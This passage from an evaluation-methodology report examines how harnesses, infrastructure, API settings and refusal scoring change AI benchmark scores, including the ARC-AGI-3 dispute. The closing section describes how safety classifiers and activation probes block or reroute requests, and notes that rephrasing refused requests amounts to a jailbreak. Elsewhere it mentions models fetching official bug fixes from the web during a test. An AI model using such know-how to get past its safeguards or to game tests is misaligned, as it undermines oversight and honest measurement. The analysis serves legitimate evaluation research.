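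Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On Level 1, excluding the faulty runs, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of the three. More capable models may therefore stop depending on the scaffold for easy tasks but still depend on it for hard ones.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025), which runs many models through common scaffolds, shows even larger gaps. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HAL compared SWE-agent, a bug-fixing scaffold, with the general-purpose HAL Generalist Agent. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. A score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance cannot explain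 gaps this wide.

Some of the generalist scaffold's scores are poor measures of a model's skill at fixing bugs. With that scaffold, o3 solved none of the 50 tasks in a run that cost $586, while Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort solved 46%. The most likely explanation is that o3 and the scaffold were incompatible in some way.

Epoch AI found smaller gaps on the full SWE-bench Verified, where switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A typical switch would move scores less. Epoch still considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agentic benchmark, especially for weaker models.

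### Experiments that found small effects

A harness comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models with three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged as a baseline. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with file-editing tools, long system prompts and automatic compaction.

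On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from solved to failed or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Overall scores moved by less than these percentages because most of the changes cancelled out.

Liu and Han then ran four of the models on a larger set of tasks, 445 of which they could score. That gave 12 comparisons, each between two harnesses running the same model. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than five points either way.

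A single run can mislead by suggesting a harness effect that is not significant over more runs. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, its scores with the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

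The experiment cannot rule out small effects on individual models. With 445 tasks, Liu and Han would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, they would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 13 points. Many published claims that one harness beats another involve smaller differences than that.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a similar test of three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was significant, and it was 1.7 points.

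The harness had a much larger effect on cost than on scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much with Claude Code as with OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. If an evaluator limits spending, the difference in cost could also change scores, because the more expensive harness would reach the limit first.

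Harness effects can also be small outside coding. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with five harnesses on 150 tasks that involved sorting scattered records, such as meeting notes, into folders. The models' average scores spanned 27.2 points, while the average effect of a harness ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points. For seven of the nine models, scores with the best and worst harness differed by at most 2.3 points. The largest difference was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

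Ou and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Terra with Codex three times under identical settings. The three average scores differed by at most 0.4 points, although individual task scores changed by an average of 5.9 points between runs. The researchers conclude that differences of about one point, which include most of the harness effects, are comparable to the variation between runs. Haiku's 5.3-point difference is harder to attribute to that variation.

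The broadest comparison comes from Harbor, in which Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task. They tested each model separately with Terminus 2 and with its developer's own scaffold: Codex for GPT models, Claude Code for Claude models and Gemini CLI for Gemini models. They analysed the scores with a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each benchmark its own baseline and estimates the effects of models and harnesses. The model effects spanned a range of 0.451, which was 5.2 times the range of 0.087 for harness effects.

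That ratio depends on which models are in the sample. Shi and colleagues included GPT-5-nano, a very small model, alongside Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which widens the range of model effects. If the estimates are on a 0-to-1 score scale, the harness range is almost 9 points, more than enough to reorder closely matched models. No model ran with another company's scaffold, so the experiment cannot show how GPT-5.4 would do in Claude Code.

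### Why the results differ so much

Zhang and colleagues claim that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks and models of similar capability, so their claim doesn't necessarily conflict with Harbor's results. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, the six leading models they compare were within 4.9 points of each other when all used the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with that scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. A harness effect of a few points can change which of two leading models scores higher, but replacing a very small model with a leading one will usually affect the score far more than any reasonable change of harness.

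Newer evidence doesn't fully support Zhang and colleagues' broader claim. Liu and Han found that changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness, and that changing the harness altered no more outcomes than a rerun did. But their models varied considerably in ability, so their study doesn't directly test the claim about closely matched models.

A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can also produce large score gaps. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A comparison of several harnesses may therefore measure how much work someone put into connecting each one.

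A single missing feature in a harness may lower a score by several points. In Liu and Han's larger test, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses. The model sometimes wrote replies that exceeded the length limit. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 OpenCode attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han repeated 73 affected tasks twice with a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. Cut-off replies probably explain only part of the gap, because this gain is not statistically significant and amounts to only six or seven tasks per run.

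Weaker models tend to be more sensitive to the harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses on 274 tasks based on practical work, such as updating records and writing reports. Models with higher average scores generally varied less from one harness to another. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 with the OpenCode harness and 25.9 with Goose. Yao and colleagues traced some of Qwen's failures to its choice of tools, and others to work that never resumed after the model had corrected a failed tool call. Opus's large gap on GAIA is an exception to the tendency.

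The gap between the best and worst harness includes chance, and it grows with the number of harnesses compared. If seven harnesses were equally good, the highest of their seven scores would still exceed the lowest by about 2.7 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, on average. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so part of their 5.0 to 9.5 point gap is probably chance. Averages across models can hide harness effects, because a harness that helps one model and hurts another can have an average effect of zero.

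### When a harness suits one model better than another

Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. Four scores from Yao and colleagues' experiment illustrate it:

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Gain from using OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.8 | 66.2 | +1.4 |
| Kimi's lead over DeepSeek | −4.8 | +3.3 | |

Both models do better with OpenCode, but Kimi gains much more, so the order of the two models depends on the harness. With the budget and tasks fixed, each score can be written as

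s(m, h) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h).

Here μ is the average of the four scores, α(m) is the model's general advantage or disadvantage, and β(h) is the harness's. The interaction, γ(m, h), is the part of the score that the other three terms don't explain. It is about −2.0 for Kimi in Claude Code and +2.0 in OpenCode, and about +2.0 and −2.0 for DeepSeek in the same two harnesses.

When two models run with the same harness, μ and β(h) cancel, and the difference between their scores is

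s(m1, h) − s(m2, h) = [α(m1) − α(m2)] + [γ(m1, h) − γ(m2, h)].

Kimi scores 0.75 points lower than DeepSeek on average across Claude Code and OpenCode. The interaction between model and harness lowers Kimi's relative score by another 4.05 points in Claude Code, for a difference of −4.8, and raises it by 4.05 in OpenCode, for a difference of +3.3. Using the same harness for both models cancels the harness's general effect, β(h), but not this interaction. Requiring Claude Code therefore favours DeepSeek, and requiring OpenCode favours Kimi, even if the organiser doesn't intend it.

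With one run per combination, either lead could be partly chance. Kimi's poor fit with Claude Code looks more reliable, because Yao and colleagues found that the pairing scored well below what they expected from their full set of ten models and seven harnesses. Liu and Han also found a reversal, in which OpenCode did worst with Qwen3.8-27B but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks. On the larger set of tasks from the same benchmark, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with DeepSeek.

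Training can make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on logs from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less.

The interaction between model and harness matters less when the dispute is over a single model. If the developer and the outsider run the same version with the same harness, γ(m, h) is identical for both and cancels, as do the other terms. It may not cancel if they run different versions, because the developer's version may suit the harness better than the public one does.

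Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well model rankings survive a change of scaffold. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, resembles the agreement between two examiners who mark the same students. A value near 1 means that two scaffolds would rank the models in almost the same way, and a value near 0 means that one ranking would say almost nothing about the other. The formula is

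ρ = (V_M + V_IM/n) / (V_M + V_IM/n + V_MA + V_e/n).

V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, and V_IM is the variance between models that depends on the task. V_MA is the variance from model–scaffold interaction, V_e is the remaining variation, including chance, and n is the number of tasks. Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by n but does not reduce V_MA.

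Across the nine HAL benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research results. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. These two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is fairly certain, but the order of the other seven is much less certain.

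Hardy and colleagues also calculated that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, were already very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore identify the best complete system reliably but still be poor at identifying the best model.

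These estimates may exaggerate how much rankings would change between current production harnesses, because HAL's data include the generalist scaffold with which o3 scored zero. An incompatibility that severe would count as interaction between model and scaffold.

### What still varies when both sides run identical code

Anthropic found one source of variation when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the company's system shut down a task's sandbox as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's cloud service let sandboxes exceed it temporarily.

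Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. Between those two extremes, the model's success rate rose by 6 percentage points and failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

Fewer crashes explain only some of the improvement. When Anthropic raised the resource limit to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell to 2.1% but the score barely moved, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. When it removed the limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the additional resources let the model use methods that had been impossible before.

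Memory limits can favour particular models. On one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under strict limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the calculations from scratch and need much less memory. Two testers with identical evaluation code but different memory limits could therefore rank these models differently.

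The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points on agentic coding leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. It also noticed, but didn't formally measure, that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but outsiders usually can't, so slow responses and crashes may lower outsiders' scores on average as well as make them less consistent.

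Network access can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official bug fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model. If a developer and an outsider used the same harness but only one blocked the web, the other's score would partly measure search rather than bug-fixing.

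With open-weight models, evaluators also choose which company runs the model. Epoch tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different API providers, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score varied between providers. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or incomplete replies, or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. These faults were more common with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, which is a problem because third-party evaluators are under the most pressure to publish when a model is new.

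In this experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally resolves such errors before publishing a benchmark score, so its published scores should contain much less of this error. The experiment shows how far off a less careful evaluator's scores could be.

Scores also depend on the type of API. According to Epoch, OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified through its Responses API than through the older Chat Completions format, which many providers support. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own API and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a customer-service test. Both figures are developers' claims about their own products. A shared harness would put everyone on the same API, but if it used Chat Completions for convenience, everyone would get the lower score.

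Scores vary by chance even when the provider and code stay the same. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much. Liu and Han cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified in which scores from ten identical runs had a spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Averaging several runs reduces this random error, but not the error from a memory limit or faulty provider that affects every run.

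METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January after moving from Vivaria to Inspect. The estimates changed somewhat, but the change cannot be attributed to Inspect alone because METR had revised its tasks at the same time. It had increased the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and had changed or removed other tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. Isolating the framework's effect would require running the same models, scaffolds and tasks in both frameworks, as Shi and colleagues did when they moved benchmarks to Harbor.

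The analysis after the runs can also change a result. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in the statistical model that turns task results into time horizons. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Two organisations could get the same result on every task and still publish different time horizons if only one had made the correction.

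## Can a common harness be neutral between providers?

A harness can run the same code for every company's models and still suit some of them better than others. A dispute in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC Prize's earlier puzzle tests, shows how large the effect can be. In July, OpenAI turned on two settings and nearly tripled a model's score on the test's public games. In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. There are good arguments for calling either harness fair.

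### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, not even the goal. It can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must work out the rules by trial and error. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a game qualified only if at least two of ten people solved it completely on first seeing it.

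ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and reserves 55 for a competition. Official scores come from the remaining 55, the semi-private set, which it uses to test commercial models through their APIs.

The score depends on how few actions the model needs. For each level that it completes,

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human took and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

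Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and total 21. A model that finishes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. If it needed twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 7%. Forgetting the rules therefore lowers a model's score substantially, because the model uses extra actions to rediscover them and is less likely to reach the later levels.

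### What the official harness discarded

ARC Prize wanted its leaderboard to measure models rather than the skill of scaffold builders. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, so it gave every model the same short prompt and simple loop, with no tools. The loop still controlled how much of the history to send back with each move, as a scaffold does, although ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness.

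Reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a long private chain of thought and then a short visible reply. The official harness sent the model the earlier game frames and visible replies but discarded the private reasoning. It also dropped the oldest turns once the history passed 175,000 characters.

Suppose a model works out after 20 moves that one key rotates a container, and that the rotation determines which side gets painted. If it replies only with the name of its next move, it loses that conclusion one move later and has to infer it again from the record of past frames. Once those frames are gone too, it has to repeat the experiment.

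How much a model lost depended on how much it wrote in its visible replies. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread posted in June, reported that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, often replied with only an action. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, but it did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, was presumably one of them.

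A harness like this can make it hard to tell why a model failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described GPT-5.5 as able to name the right idea but unable to commit to it. In one game, the model noticed the mirror effect, then drifted through comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that lost its private reasoning after every move might well behave like that. But ARC Prize based the description on a special run in which it prompted the model for more explicit explanations, which may have preserved some of the model's reasoning. Opus 4.7 scored even lower, at 0.18%, so lost reasoning was probably not the only problem.

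### How OpenAI raised Sol's score

On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record score of 30.16% for Anthropic's new model. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Five days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), for which Bigio and Sanders had rebuilt the harness on OpenAI's Responses API and turned on two features that the company uses in ChatGPT and Codex.

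Retained reasoning links each request to the previous response, so the model can draw on its earlier private reasoning. Compaction summarises old turns instead of dropping them.

On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. It also observed that Sol spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and followed more coherent strategies.

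These figures come only from the public games, so the 38.3% is comparable with Sol's 13.3% but not with its official 7.8%. The 38.3% also does not show that Sol beat Opus 5, the claim reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the semi-private games in the official harness, and OpenAI did not test Opus 5 with equivalent settings.

ARC Prize's paper calls the public games easier than the other set, but its testing policy calls them harder. Sol did better on the public games when it played both sets in the official harness.

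### Equal settings or equal opportunity?

ARC Prize responded that its official scores use a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Its co-founder, François Chollet, was more accommodating in comments quoted by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose API settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that all API users could turn on. OpenAI's settings clearly meet the second condition. They probably meet the first too, since the company trains and deploys its models with them.

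Chollet also saw "a potential parity issue" if different providers used different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and costs clearly. If one company's compaction were better than another's, the score would partly measure the company's API. A company could also put tools behind its API, where outsiders can't see them. ARC Prize had predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from harness research would end up behind the companies' APIs, as chain-of-thought reasoning had.

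Identical settings don't guarantee equal treatment either. The Decoder says ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Claude's API already offered. Even when the requests are identical, discarding private reasoning loses more information for a model whose visible replies contain little.

Comparison with people favours letting models retain their reasoning between moves, because ARC Prize tries to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure, and its human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The best argument for the official harness is that everything the model carries forward is in plain text, whereas ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning state that OpenAI preserves.

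### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness was the official one, with the newer prompt that invites notes. The Provider Adapter harness used the model provider's own context-management features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private set:

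| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
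| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost $2,641 less. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level. On games Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter, although scores so close to 100% left little room for improvement. An evaluator who had run only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games.

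The Standard score was also twice as high with no effort as with low effort. This may be because, with private reasoning turned off, Astra worked things out in its visible replies, which the harness kept. At low effort, it may have done more of that work in private and lost it.

The differences among the six Provider Adapter scores may not mean much, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging. The highest score is 99.9%, and the other five lie between 96.7% and 98.6%. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the score is 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the other harness.

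ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, the Standard runs would have stopped after a smaller share of the work, and the gap might have been even wider.

The two harnesses measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface, in which each model chooses what to write down. Astra was unusually good at this. It kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it developed, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a mechanism of colour 10 to length 2. A high Standard score therefore depends partly on note-taking. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

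The Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays when it can use the memory features its provider designed for it, so it is the better test of what Astra can do. The Standard harness is more useful for a controlled comparison, as long as the reader understands that the models' only memory is their visible notes and recent history.

ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, but at launch OpenAI simply announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared that score with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this mistake.

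The 92.1-point gap between those scores comes from two changes. Moving from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 points, and moving Astra to the Provider Adapter, with a different effort setting, accounts for the other 37.2. The split could have been different if Sol had changed harness first, since Sol might have gained more or less than Astra did. Even so, most of Astra's improvement over Sol doesn't depend on the new harness.

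By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ARC-AGI-3 scores between 97% and 100% for new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anyone comparing those scores with Astra's needs to know which harness produced each one.

### Which feature makes the difference?

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate their effects by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in four versions of ARC Prize's harness.

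| Harness | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Standard with summaries | Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
| Summaries without notes | Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Retained | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, without retaining any reasoning. Any evaluator can ask any model for a summary, so a common harness could apparently recover much of the lost performance while treating every provider alike. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and retaining the private reasoning raised it by more than that.

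The percentages depend heavily on which games and runs were counted. Lencevicius chose games with a large known gap and counted one run per game in each harness, though two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. He also replaced one run under a rule he adopted after seeing its result. Counting the original run would raise the third average from 36.3 to 49.7. The benefit of summaries came mostly from two games, where the score rose from 18 to 100 and from 5 to 100.

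His other experiment is much better controlled. He built short simulated tasks in which a model sees a fact early and needs it much later to choose among ten options. With the full history, OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped the oldest turns, the model chose correctly in only 15, about as many as guessing would get right. But if it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right every time.

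Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast. It answered all 200 questions correctly when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't, because it declined to guess. Inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes raised its success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the necessary fact in only 21.5% of episodes, presumably because the model didn't know what it would need later.

This helps explain why ARC-AGI-3 is so sensitive to lost history when many coding tests are not. A coding agent can reopen a file if it forgets the contents, but a model that forgets a rule it inferred three levels ago has to use up actions testing it again. However, Lencevicius's simulated tasks don't involve real work and didn't test retained reasoning.

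### A gap in configuration, not access

In this case, ARC Prize could remove the gap without special permission. The Provider Adapter relies on documented API features that any developer can use, as The Next Web points out. ARC Prize did not need Astra's weights or a version without safeguards. Once it used those features, it got the 99.9% itself, on games that it controlled. This result confirms that OpenAI's settings can matter a great deal, but it does not replicate Sol's 38.3%.

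ARC Prize had lacked a harness that matched the way OpenAI trains and deploys its models. The features were public, but it was harder to know that they mattered this much. Chollet said the two organisations had gone back and forth a good deal over how to test OpenAI's models, especially over compaction. OpenAI said it had previously traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages.

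Any shared harness would have removed this disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize. With the official harness, both would have reported roughly 13.3% for Sol on the public games, well below what it could do.

GPT-5.5's gain from compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges is a second example, since an attacker may need information from much earlier, such as a password or a record of a failed attempt. The cyber result comes from OpenAI itself, but Lencevicius's controlled experiment makes it plausible.

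OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on evaluations that use its Responses API, retained reasoning and compaction. This advice also favours OpenAI's scores. It makes sense for testing how OpenAI's models perform in OpenAI's products, but evaluators would have to give other companies' models equivalent features before ranking them. Evaluators who use these features also depend on OpenAI to store a reasoning state that they can't inspect or move to another service.

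### Scores from harnesses with more tools

Chollet's distinction becomes harder to apply when a harness adds tools. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness, compared with the model's official 30.16%. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* credits the harness for the difference.

The two scores aren't comparable, because the tasks were almost certainly different. Strands reports results from 25 games, which is the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, community scores on ARC-AGI-3 use public games and are self-reported. Scores this high on the public games are also poor evidence of general ability, because ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying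 moves that people made.

Strands also gave Opus 5 tools that the official harness lacks. The model could search a complete log of the game, write and run programs, and check their output before choosing its next moves. Strands describes this as the minimal harness that developers use in production, but it built the setup on PRO-LONG, a system other researchers had developed to play ARC-AGI-3. The basic tools are general-purpose, but the way Strands combined them may not be, and Chollet's rule would probably exclude the setup.

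*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It describes a harness that lets agents write working models of each game in code and store what they learn. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% in that harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The model and the games are the same in all three cases, so the extra 47 points over OpenAI's result probably come mainly from the tools, the stored memory and the way NVIDIA organised the agents. These scores don't show how Sol would do on games the harness's designers had never seen.

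## What changes when evaluators get a model that does not refuse?

ARC Prize closed the gap between its results and OpenAI's by using settings available to any API customer. Refusals are harder to get around because the provider trains them into the model or applies them on its own servers, and no harness setting can turn them off. On tests of dangerous skills, such as writing software exploits or planning experiments with viruses, an outsider testing the public model can get far lower scores than the developer gets with the same code. Giving the outsider a version that doesn't refuse removes most of that difference, but that version may also differ from the released model in other ways.

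### How refusals lower a score

Refusal training makes the model decline a request or give a "safe completion", an answer that stops short of what the user asked for. Classifiers can work in stages. With Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the model that Anthropic released in September 2026, a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and flags anything related to cyberattacks. A second model then either blocks the conversation or lets it continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar system that can pause an answer partway through while a separate system checks it for harm.

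A harness only sends and receives text. It can rephrase a refused request or send it again, but that amounts to an attempted jailbreak, and the score then depends partly on how good the attempt is.

Long tasks give safeguards more chances to intervene. Suppose they block 1% of turns and a block ends the attempt. A model that could otherwise solve every 100-turn task would then solve only about 37% of them, because the chance of completing 100 turns without a block is 0.99¹⁰⁰.

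Some blocks are easy to miss because another model answers the request. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests that Anthropic tried, so an outsider who ran those tests on the model would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Take an invented test of 100 tasks. The model refuses 30 of them and solves 70% of the other 70, which makes 49. The same run can produce three different scores:

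| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 49/100 | 49% |
| Leave them out | 49/70 | 70% |
| Count them as successes | 79/100 | 79% |

Let r be the share of tasks the model refuses, p its success rate on the tasks it attempts, and q the success rate it would have on the refused tasks if it tried them. Without refusals, it would score

(1 − r)p + rq.

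Counting refusals as failures assumes the model could solve none of the refused tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it could solve all of them. Leaving them out assumes it would solve them at the same rate as the tasks it attempted, which is wrong if the refused tasks are harder. If the model could solve only 9 of the 30 refused tasks, it would score 58% if it never refused, and the 70% score that leaves refusals out would be 12 points too high.

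In cybersecurity, the refused tasks are probably harder than the rest. Fable 5.1's safeguards let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but block many of the steps that turn a vulnerability into an attack. OpenAI's testing suggests that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. If other models have the same strengths, an evaluator who drops the blocked tasks will mostly keep tasks that models do well. Dropping refusals also makes models harder to compare, because two models that refuse different tasks are scored on different tests.

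It is safer to report all three outcomes: 49% solved, 21% failed and 30% refused. Readers can then see that the score without refusals would be between 49% and 79%. In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to state whether refusals affected the results and how many samples the refusals compromised.

How refusals are scored can decide whether a model crosses a warning threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, and the company treats 80% as the warning threshold. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the unadjusted count and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals and safe completions as correct. If the unadjusted count marked all of those responses wrong, they made up 18.8% of the answers, and excluding them would give a score of almost exactly 80%.

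The 83.8% counts every refused question as correct, so the model can't score higher, which makes it a sensible figure for ruling out danger. It is weaker evidence that the model has the knowledge, because guessing among the four possible answers on the refused questions would have brought the score to only about 70%.

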